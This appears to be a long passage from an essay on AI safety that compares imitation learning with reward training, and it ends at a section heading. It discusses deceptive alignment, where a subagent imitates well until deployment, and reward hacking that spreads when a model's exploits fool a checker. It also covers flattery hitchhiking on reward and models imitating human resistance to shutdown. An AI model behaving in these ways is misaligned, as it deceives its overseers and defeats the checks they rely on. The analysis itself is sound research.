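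**Cartesian Demon.** Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computer program consistent with its past observations and gives shorter programs more weight. This weighting is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. Some short programs simulate whole universes, some of which might contain intelligent beings. Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that such beings would have a reason to influence the predictor, and could do so effectively. They could output data that match human behaviour for a long time, then insert a false prediction at a crucial moment, for instance to get people to build an AI that serves the beings.

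Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor can explain its data without the beings. "These data come from a random important world" is a simpler explanation than "beings chose to broadcast data from a random important world", and it fits the data equally well. Christiano defended the argument in 2021, in the discussion under Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He argued that if a civilisation has only a 1% chance of making the attempt, this adds just 7 bits to the explanation, and that the civilisation can write its message in many places at once. Cohen objected that the beings have no evidence about which part of their universe the predictor reads, so their guesses can't beat chance. The two have not settled this. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also argues that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program,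 strictly speaking, can't use it or simulate anyone who does.

The dispute probably matters little for language models, because training adjusts a single network in small steps rather than weighing every possible program. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself considers the argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment in 2019. In their scenario, a subagent with a long-term goal works out that it is in training, and that training will change it if the model imitates badly. It therefore makes the model imitate well until deployment, and then pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, although Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any kind of training. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that an imitator would form the necessary beliefs,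 since predicting human behaviour doesn't require them. The subagent would have to believe that its world continues after the current training step, and that a slightly altered network in the future is still "itself".

They also reply that the subagent couldn't protect itself. In training, its only useful act is to approve whatever the imitating part of the network produces. That takes no ability, they argue, so training should put the subagent's parameters to better use, and its ability to plan would decay. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both images and audio, then loses its skill with audio as training continues on images alone.

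Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, because the decay happens only if something pushes the parameters. If the subagent approves every output with complete confidence, small changes to its planning barely affect the output, so the gradient on those parameters could be close to zero, though they think it very unlikely to be exactly zero. The decay would then have to come from competition for space in the network or from a penalty on large parameters. Training data also now includes a great deal about how developers train and deploy models, which makes the necessary beliefs easier to form. Of the six objections, this one holds up best, but it shows only that a deceptive imitator is possible and gives no reason to think one is likely.

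### How accurate the imitation has to be

Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on a model that imitates people "well", and KL divergence gives a way to work out how well is enough. Let $p$ be the demonstrator's probability distribution over whole episodes, where an episode is everything that happens from the start of a task to its end. Let $\pi$ be the imitator's distribution. Suppose the demonstrator never causes some event $E$, and the imitator causes it with probability $q$. Sorting episodes into those with $E$ and those without it cannot increase the divergence, so

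$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) \;\ge\; 0 \cdot \log\frac{0}{q} + 1 \cdot \log\frac{1}{1-q} = -\log(1-q),$$

where the term with the zero counts as zero. Rearranging gives

$$q \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p \| \pi)}.$$

Imitation learning minimises this same divergence. If it is 0.01 nats over a whole episode, the imitator causes $E$ in at most about 1% of episodes. The bound applies to anything the demonstrator never does, so nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance.

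The difficulty is that the divergence adds up over the steps of an episode.

| Average divergence per step (nats) | Steps | Total (nats) | Highest possible chance of $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 70 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

At 0.01 nats per step, the bound is useless after 1,000 steps. Ord guesses that a long agent task takes a million tokens. If each token counts as a step, the bound is useless over a task of that length even for an imitator a thousand times more accurate.

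An imitator may be safe even when the bound is useless, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which the whole error goes into causing $E$. Much of a real model's error may go into harmless things like word choice, but developers can't tell from the total divergence. They can't easily measure the divergence either. The cross-entropy loss they measure is, on average, the divergence plus the entropy of human text, and nobody knows that entropy to within 0.00001 nats per token.

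The bound is also weaker if the demonstrator sometimes causes $E$. If the demonstrator causes $E$ in one episode out of 1,000, a divergence of 0.01 nats per episode allows the imitator to cause it in up to about 1.35% of episodes, more than 13 times as often.

### How errors compound

Demonstrations show what people do in the situations they get into. After a mistake, the imitator may be in a situation that none of its demonstrators met. Training has taught it little about what to do there, so another mistake becomes more likely.

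Suppose an imitator gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its steps wrong in familiar situations, and after its first mistake it gets everything wrong. In an episode of $T$ steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$, and that mistake makes at most $T$ steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per episode, but compounding could raise this to as many as 10. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) credit this result to Ross and Bagnell, who in 2010 also found a training method that reduces the bound to $T\varepsilon$ when the imitator can recover from its mistakes.

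For a language model, the situation includes everything it has written so far. If it writes one strange sentence, it has to continue from a text that contains that sentence, and its training data may contain nothing similar.

Most of the theory assumes that the environment restarts, so the learner can try again after a mistake. Many real tasks don't allow this. A sales representative who offends a client can't restart the relationship, and no simulation could anticipate everything a client might need.

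### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

Cohen and colleagues prove a bound for environments that never restart, using an imitator that can query the demonstrator. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight that reflects how plausible it is before any data arrive. Whenever the demonstrator acts, weight shifts to the models that predicted the action.

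At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It picks each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives that action. If the kept models give different probabilities, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

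For example, suppose the imitator has kept two models and there are three possible actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 70, 30 and 0%, and the other gives 50, 20 and 30%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it takes the first 50% of the time, the second 20% of the time, and never takes the third on its own. It asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the third action is disastrous and the demonstrator would never take it, the imitator is safe as long as it has kept the true model of the demonstrator.

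Write $w$ for the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the kept ones forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. It follows that if the demonstrator would never cause an event, the imitator causes it with probability at most $\alpha/w$ over its whole lifetime, however many steps that includes. (This assumes that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it.) They also show that the questions become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

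$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Their main theorem covers events that the demonstrator causes rarely. Let $P_d$ be the probability of a bad event within $t$ steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, and $P_i$ the probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge while the true model remains among the kept ones. Then

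$$P_i \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \dfrac{t^2 s}{27 P_d} - 3 \log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3 P_d^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

As $P_d$ approaches zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly, because $P_d$ appears only inside logarithms.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices clearly don't follow their preferences. The imitator had 531,441 possible models of the agent, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

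The proofs guarantee much less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, the chance of an event that the agent would never cause is at most about one in 190 million. But $s$ is then about $2 \times 10^{50}$. For an event that the agent causes rarely, the theorem gives no useful bound unless the agent's own probability of causing it is below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{16}}$, even over a single step. The researchers call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

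Applying the method to a language model raises larger problems. The true demonstrator has to be on the list of models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Developers also have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. A commenter on Cohen's 2021 post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, described a case in which only one wrong model at a time makes a different prediction from the right one, so each question eliminates only that model. The number of questions then grows as $1/w$, and the commenter guessed that $w$ could be below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a real person. Cohen agreed about the worst case but called it preposterous in practice, because most wrong models would soon make mistakes and a single question could eliminate a large share of them.

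The imitator also needs a lot of computation, because it has to run every model it still considers plausible, whereas ordinary training produces one network. A commenter on the same post thought this might multiply the computation needed for each action by $2^{100}$ or more. Asking for help isn't always safe either, since there may be no time to wait for an answer. Some versions of the approach need less computation. In a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues, the imitator deferred to the demonstrator when a small group of imitators disagreed with one another, and this made it more robust. But the experiment used an environment that restarts, and it came without the lifetime guarantee.

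### What pretraining actually imitates

Cohen and Hutter have in mind a model that learns from records of what people did. Pretraining data are much more varied and include novels in which machines exterminate humanity, an event that no human has ever caused. This is harmless while the model's output is only a story. But some text can do harm directly, such as a phishing email used in a fraud or malicious code that a computer runs. A model that imitates such texts accurately and has access to email or a terminal can commit real crimes while staying within human behaviour.

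Machine-written training text undermines the premise that an imitator is unlikely to do what no human has ever done. More than half of K2's pretraining tokens are synthetic, so K2 is partly imitating other models, some of which may have learned from reward. The absence of a behaviour from human history is little evidence that those models would avoid it.

The argument applies even less directly to the models that companies release. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that training keeps close to a purely predictive model. The argument covers at most that predictive model.

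Better imitation wouldn't remove every danger, because people have motives that would be worrying in a powerful machine. Most people would resist an attempt to kill them, so a language model that resists being shut down may be imitating them correctly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson, Cohen and colleagues write that pretraining plausibly teaches models to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that AI with such drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous. They propose training a model to estimate how likely statements are to be true, so that it can predict human behaviour without imitating it.

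## Whether imitation limits ability, and whether the limit protects anyone

People who trust imitation may have either of two limits in mind. The limit on ability is that a model that copies people can't do anything better than they can. The limit on conduct is that it won't do anything they wouldn't do. *Imitation ceiling* usually means the limit on ability. A model can have one limit without the other. It might design drugs better than any chemist while behaving like an ordinary, conscientious one. A weak model might do things that no person would, such as repeating one sentence forever.

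The limit on ability matters for safety because it is why some people trust imitators. The critic of Cohen and Hutter who trusted imitators only because they would be weak also called weakness a poor long-term guarantee, since countless AI designs are safe if their makers keep them weak enough.

### Outplaying the players in the data

In chess, an imitator can beat everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models to predict the next character in written records of human games, without showing them a board or giving them the rules. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating. The first two reached about 1500, but the third did no better than its best players. On the usual rating scale, a 500-point lead, which is roughly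 what the first model had over its best players, should give a score of about 95%.

The gain came from the way the models chose their moves. A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probabilities. Developers can lower a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, which makes likely tokens even likelier:

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

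At $\tau = 1$ the model's move probabilities are unchanged, and near zero it almost always picks its first choice. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the other 60% are spread across a dozen different mistakes. A perfect imitator finds the best move 40% of the time at $\tau = 1$, but almost always finds it when $\tau$ is near zero, because it is the players' most common choice.

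Zhang and colleagues prove that, without lowering the temperature, the model can't beat its best demonstrator if every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. The model's expected score is then the average of the demonstrators' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. In their chess experiments, the model trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's preferred move 22.6% of the time at normal temperature and 29.6% near zero. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions where players often blunder.

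Voting removes only the mistakes that differ from player to player. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model gained nothing for this reason, because a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. The stronger players' moves also varied less. The researchers stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

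Lowering the temperature also changes conduct. If 5% of programmers in the data delete a failing test and 60% skip a security check, an imitator near zero temperature never deletes the test and always skips the check. The argument about conduct relies on the imitator doing these things as often as humans do, which is no longer the case.

### Combining what different people know

The proof about averages assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every question. In real text, lawyers write more about law and doctors more about medicine. Suppose each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% in the other's, so that on an even mix of questions each scores 55%. If both wrote equally often about everything, an imitator would score 55% too. But if 90% of the text on each subject comes from the expert in that subject, the imitator scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 83\%$,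 even at normal temperature.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether imitation limits ability by training models on the writing of simulated experts about fictional people and places. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model got over 80% right at zero temperature. In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough of these experts, the model's answers were almost perfect.

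Questions that no single expert could answer were harder. For example, a question might ask who governs a person's birthplace when one expert knows where the person was born and another knows who governs that place. The model got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. It got over 60% when it could write out the intermediate fact first. So imitation can produce an answer that none of the experts knew, at least when the pieces are in the data. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the experts has.

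Running an imitator faster and in many copies is a cruder way to raise ability. Suppose an imitator is only as good as one competent programmer, but it works ten times as fast and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Together they do the work of 100,000 programmers. Each copy may behave as a programmer would, but no programmer has ever had a workforce like that. The copies also share their weaknesses, so a message that tricks one of them will probably trick the rest. Even if we knew of a firm limit on what one copy does, we could infer little from it about what all of them do together.

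### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) questions whether the training objective is limited to human ability. Its example is a hypothetical web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To write "8051 = 83 × 97", a person picks two primes and multiplies them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8051 first and has to factor it, which for large enough primes is far harder than anything the writer did. Similarly, a scientist only has to record the result of an experiment, while the model has to predict it. People also spend hours writing text that the model has to predict as it goes.

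Training therefore keeps pushing a model to improve after it has reached human level. Reviewers of the essay accepted this but disputed its stronger claim that the model's task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that being human has no built-in maximum either, since people also fall short of what they are trying to do. A real network also doesn't learn everything the objective favours. Lists of large prime products, for example, are a tiny part of the web, and a network can reduce its loss far more easily by learning more common patterns.

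The essay's comparison with an actress matters more for safety. An actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes can play that person without being equally prone to error. Similarly, a model that continues a weak student's essay should write a weak essay, however much it knows. A model's ordinary output may therefore look human-level or worse even when the model is more capable. Tests of that output would understate what the model could do with a different prompt or further training.

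### A thousand attempts and a checker

An imitator can also exceed its usual level without further training by trying many times. Suppose it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, its pass@k (the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts) is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99% for 5,000. Only about five of the 5,000 answers will be right, so they are of little use unless a reliable checker can find a right one. With such a checker, the user gets a solution 99% of the time, even though a single attempt nearly always fails.

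The method fails when successes are too rare. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At one in $10^{20}$, it would need more attempts than anyone could run.

The checker also selects answers by score, so if it is flawed, it can bring back the reward hacking that someone used a pure imitator to avoid. Suppose the imitator solves a problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 1,000 it writes a wrong answer that fools the checker. Then 10 of every 11 passing answers are wrong. Harder problems make this worse, because honest solutions become rarer while wrong answers that fool the checker may stay just as common.

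Selection is still milder than reward training in that it caps how much more likely a bad action can become. If a single attempt contains some bad action with probability $q$, the answer chosen from $k$ attempts contains it with probability at most $kq$, because the chosen answer can contain it only if at least one attempt does. So if the imitator does something once in 10 million attempts, the best of 1,000 attempts contains it at most once in 10,000. Reward training has no such cap, because each round starts from the behaviour that the previous round reinforced. But the cap covers only the chosen answer, and if the attempts are actions on a live computer instead of drafts, all 1,000 of them take effect.

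### What self-play added in Go

The board game Go allows a direct comparison of learning from people and learning from reward. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reward training. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then explored 1,600 simulated continuations and usually found stronger moves than the network's first suggestions. Training shifted the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate towards the actual winner. The move probabilities were trained with a cross-entropy loss, as in imitation, but the network was copying an improved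 version of itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero and at first also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and it eventually came to play variations they didn't know more often. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

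The result shows that imitation left a lot of ability unlearned, but not that it had reached a fixed maximum. A larger network or more human games might have produced a stronger imitator. Search also contributed a great deal, since the final network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Most work lacks Go's exact rules, perfect simulator and undisputed winner. Still, in Go, reward training lifted the limits on both ability and conduct, since the resulting player surpassed people and played less like them than the imitator did.

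### Learning that continues after training

The ways past the ceiling that need only imitation don't show that a model can keep building new knowledge for years, as people do, and Byrnes thinks it can't. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes describes a language-model-style network that watches another program teach itself the video game Breakout over a million training steps. Developers then freeze the network's parameters, as they usually do before releasing a language model. The network may well play as the other program did at some stage of its training. But to keep improving, it would have to reproduce, with fixed parameters, what the other program achieves by repeatedly changing its parameters. An ideal learner that considered every possible program could find and run the other program's learning method, but Byrnes argues that a real network can't, because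 what it can compute is much more restricted.

On this view, a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the years-long process by which Joe would create a field that isn't in the data. Byrnes imagines removing all linear algebra from a model's training data, then putting textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because the concepts build on one another and the network has only a fixed number of layers to make sense of them each time it produces a token.

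A commenter replied that the model can write notes, which feed the results of its late layers back into its early ones. The number of steps therefore isn't fixed, and reward training could teach the model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that notes are like more textbook pages, which the same unchanged network has to understand afresh every time. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, since existing fields already supply most of the concepts. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment at the time, and neither side's intuition seems a good substitute for running it.

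If Byrnes is right, learning only by imitation greatly limits a system's ability. Developers could add a system that keeps learning from experience, but the result would no longer be a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument wouldn't cover it. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind.

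One opponent hopes to avoid this with an agent that only imitates, but does so faithfully enough to learn as people do. Byrnes suggested a test in which AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, teaches itself up to a rating of 2500, and a second network is trained on the full record of its progress. The test is whether the second network can continue to 3500 with its parameters frozen. Byrnes is sure that no imitator could. The opponent agreed about current methods but expected that a future imitator could do it if it had a simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would.

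Even if that works, it isn't obviously safe. An imitator that learns as people do would form new beliefs, and perhaps new aims, from its own experience in situations its demonstrators never faced, and these might differ from those people would form there.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond the people whose work it learned to imitate. In 2026, language models produced results that no mathematician had found, including one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of n points in the plane.

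Nobody had found these proofs before, so the models couldn't have copied them from people. A model can therefore learn most of what it knows from people and still exceed the best person. But today's leading models learn from both imitation and reward, so the proofs don't settle whether imitation alone would have been enough. It might have been, because a proof checker can pick out one success among thousands of failures. A fairer test would give a base model the same number of attempts and the same checker.

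The proofs also make Byrnes's objection harder to defend, without refuting it. In March 2026 Byrnes could cite a view among mathematicians that language models hadn't come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Since then, models have solved problems that had defeated experts for decades. Byrnes replied in July that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand such results through concepts they already have, which suggests that the models didn't need new ones. But Byrnes was thinking mainly of the unit distance result. Byrnes understood that the model's reasoning for some other results, such as one on the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, was still unpublished, which left mathematicians puzzled about how it had found the answer. Reward training may also have supplied some of what Byrnes thinks imitation lacks. Success in a subject where a program can check answers perfectly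 is weak evidence about politics or business, where no program can.

### When a ceiling is a safety margin

A limit on a model's ability protects people only if it exists, is below the level needed to cause serious harm, and holds whatever people later do with the model.

Imitation does put some ceiling on ability. The chess model that learned from players rated up to 1500 gained nothing from voting, and the Go network that learned from people soon fell behind. But the ceiling depends on the temperature, the room to write out reasoning and the number of attempts, and it isn't at the level of the best demonstrator. Relying on it as a safety margin requires knowing where it is, and nobody has a way to calculate that in advance. Byrnes's limit on open-ended learning might be more stable, but the evidence for it is mostly thought experiments.

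The ceiling is also too high to prevent many serious harms. People with ordinary abilities commit fraud, write destructive software and start wars. A model that combines the skills of many experts and runs in thousands of copies could do much of this on a larger scale. Another critic of Cohen and Hutter's paper pointed out that some people actively want humanity to die out, and a model could imitate them. The ceiling may still be low enough to prevent the most extreme outcomes. In July 2026 Byrnes was confident that language models would never invent technology centuries ahead of ours, and leaned towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity.

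The limit's survival is the hardest condition to meet, because the limit depends on how a model is trained and used, and the next user can change both. Anyone who can run the model can draw more samples from it and add a checker, and anyone who can train it can add reward. According to Cohen and colleagues, the makers of all the leading language models had added reward training by 2025. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, since a limit that makes a model safe by keeping it weak also makes it less useful. AlphaGo's first network learned from human experts and might have stayed near their level, but DeepMind added reward training and search, and AlphaGo became the first program to beat a world champion at Go.

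## How reward training finds and spreads behaviour nobody demonstrated

AlphaGo Zero found strong moves that no professional had shown it. Reward training can find exploits in the same way. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and human players try to finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. An agent trained to imitate people racing would not have learned this behaviour, which is a classic case of specification gaming.

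### From a lucky attempt to a habit

In reward training, the model generates attempts, choosing its tokens partly at random. A checker scores the attempts, and an update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The updated model generates the next batch, so the rewarded behaviour appears slightly more often and has more chances to be rewarded again. Imitation on a fixed dataset has no such loop, because the model's outputs don't affect what it is trained on.

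Randomness produces new behaviour, and the training cycle can build on it. Suppose an exploit needs two unusual moves, and the model makes each in 1% of attempts. If the moves are independent, both occur in one attempt in 10,000. But if the first move earns partial credit by itself, training may raise its frequency to 50%. The full exploit then occurs in one attempt in 200, often enough for reward to strengthen it directly.

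Reward training can't strengthen a behaviour that the model never produces. An exploit that the model uses in 0.2% of attempts has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 8 attempts, and an 86% chance of appearing among 1,000. A one-in-a-billion trick probably wouldn't appear in a million attempts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this limit applies to motives as well as actions, because reward can only evaluate the ones that the model tries.

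### An exploit against honest work

A simple equation describes what happens once the exploit has appeared. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that use the exploit, $r_E$ the average reward of those attempts, and $r_H$ the average reward of honest ones. In an idealised form of reward training,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = r_E - r_H.$$

The quantity $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ is the log-odds of the exploit. It is negative while the exploit is the rarer strategy and zero when the two are equally common. One unit of training, $t$, is enough to multiply the odds by about 2.7 when one strategy always passes and the other always fails. If the exploit starts at a share $q_0$ and earns more than honest work, it draws level after

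$$t^* = \frac{1}{r_E - r_H}\,\log\frac{1-q_0}{q_0}.$$

For an exploit that starts at 0.2% and always passes, the logarithm is 6.21. If honest attempts pass 2% of the time, the exploit becomes as common as honest attempts after $6.21/0.98$, or about 6.3 units. If they pass 90% of the time, this takes $6.21/0.10$, or about 62 units. If the developers block the exploit so that it never passes, it earns less reward than honest attempts and becomes rarer. A model that imitated the original attempts perfectly would keep using the exploit 0.2% of the time.

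| Units of training | Exploit's share, honest work passes 2% | Exploit's share, honest work passes 90% | Exploit blocked, honest work passes 90% | Imitation of the original attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 21% | 0.3% | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.5% | under 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 62 | almost 100% | 50% | under 0.001% | 0.2% |

An exploit spreads fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly. If the model learns to tell hard problems from easy ones, it may cheat only on the hard ones. This is plausible, since *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reward training can lead a model to use different strategies, learned from its pretraining data, for different problems.

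Fine-tuning a model on its own passing attempts gives a similar result. When honest work passes 2% of the time, an exploit used in 0.2% of all attempts makes up 9% of the passing ones. A model that imitates the passing attempts will use the exploit 9% of the time, and 83% of the time after a second round. When honest work passes 90% of the time, the exploit takes 59 rounds to become as common as honest work.

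Real models also get better at honest work during training. If honest attempts passed 2% of the time for the first three units of training and 90% of the time after that, the exploit would need about 36 units to become as common as honest attempts. It would still make up nearly 4% of attempts when the improvement came, many times its starting share. Training a model by imitation until it is fairly competent, before giving it any reward, would avoid much of this early growth.

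Catching some of the cheating may not be enough. If a caught exploit scores zero, a checker that catches half the cases leaves the exploit with an average reward of 0.5. That is less than honest work earns on a task where it succeeds 90% of the time, but 25 times what it earns where it succeeds 2% of the time. On the harder task, the checker has to catch more than 98% of cases before the exploit stops becoming more common. It also has to maintain that rate as new variants appear, because any variant it consistently misses still earns full reward.

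The equation overstates how fast a rare exploit spreads under the plain policy gradient, where the size of the push also depends on how often the model samples each strategy. For two strategies with one adjustable score each, the right side becomes $2q(1-q)(r_E - r_H)$. At a share of 0.2%, that is about 250 times smaller than in the idealised equation, and nearly four-fifths of the time the exploit takes to spread is spent reaching 1%. Common recipes lie between the two, since dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a rare success more weight.

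A toy model by the research group Geodesic follows the plain version. Honest work earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while the exploit always earns 1. A third option earns less than either. When the exploit and honest work start out equally common, the model learns the exploit. When the exploit starts out rare, the model first learns to work honestly, then switches to the exploit if training goes on for long enough. With small batches, some runs sample the exploit early by chance and adopt it from a starting point that would otherwise have looked safe.

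An exploit that spreads slowly enough may not take over before training ends. Pretraining and SFT therefore affect the outcome even when reward training spreads the exploit, because they set how common it is at the start. In the idealised equation, if honest work passes 2% of the time, making the exploit a hundred times rarer at the start delays it by only 4.7 units of time. In the plain policy gradient, the same change makes the wait nearly a hundred times longer. How much a good starting point protects against the exploit depends heavily on details of the training recipe that developers rarely choose with that protection in mind.

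### Traits that come along with success

Reward can also spread a trait that earns nothing. In Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the starting point is an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let $s$ measure how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies that attempt's probability. If $T$ is the average of $s$ over all attempts, then one step changes it by

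$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The right side is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with more of the trait tend to gain probability. (For traits measured inside the network, a second term covers changes in how the network represents them.)

For example, suppose a quarter of a model's attempts pass, and one training step multiplies the probability of each passing attempt by 1.3 and of each failing one by 0.9. If 40% of passing attempts and 20% of failing ones contain flattery, the step raises the share of attempts with flattery from 25% to 26.5%, even though the checker doesn't test for flattery. Flattery may not help attempts pass, and might be more common in passing attempts only because the same style of answer leads to both flattery and success.

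Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait correlated with better answers became more common, and one correlated with worse answers became less common, although the reward did not depend on either trait. If no possible answer had a trait, its frequency stayed at zero.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from the user, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but when suggestions were usually right, answers that followed them tended to be rewarded. The researchers measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model's answers over 100 updates, and the equation's estimate closely followed the measured change.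 Because the model is small and the trait is simple, the result is better evidence that the equation can account for changes during training than for any forecast about large models.

The equation also holds for an imitation step, but imitation stops increasing the trait once it is as common in the model's output as in the data. Under reward, the trait can keep growing as long as it is correlated with higher scores. Predicting side effects therefore requires knowing what the model's successful attempts have in common, which changes as the model changes.

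### Right behaviour, wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is correct. The model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one elsewhere. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gives the example of an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal that is always the only red object in training. Training selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. If another red object is added, the agent's past rewards don't show whether it will go to that object or to the goal.

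Geodesic modelled this with three patterns of thought. One mostly fails at the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but only one keeps doing the intended task outside training. The checker scores only results, so it gives both successful patterns the same reward, and whichever is more common at the start increases its lead. In three runs with different starting mixtures, the model's success rate in training rose in exactly the same way, but the model behaved well outside training only in the run that began with more of the well-behaved pattern. According to Geodesic, Barzdukas and colleagues produced similar dynamics in 2026 in models they had first fine-tuned on mixed transcripts.

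Imitation can also lead to goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a rule that fits its data but fails elsewhere. The office manager's paper orders, for example, don't reveal how far ahead the manager plans. But demonstrations restrict a model more tightly than rewards do, because they show how people did the task as well as the result. If they include written reasoning, the model has to reproduce that too. A checker that runs tests on finished code accepts any reasoning that leads to passing code, including a plan to satisfy the checker.

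It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, and observed the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour there. This fits Turner's example, since a bright colour may be easier to learn than the property the designer intended. It also suggests a practical limit to how well people can predict these goals, because the features salient to a network may not be salient to a person.

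### Why varied training may favour pursuing reward

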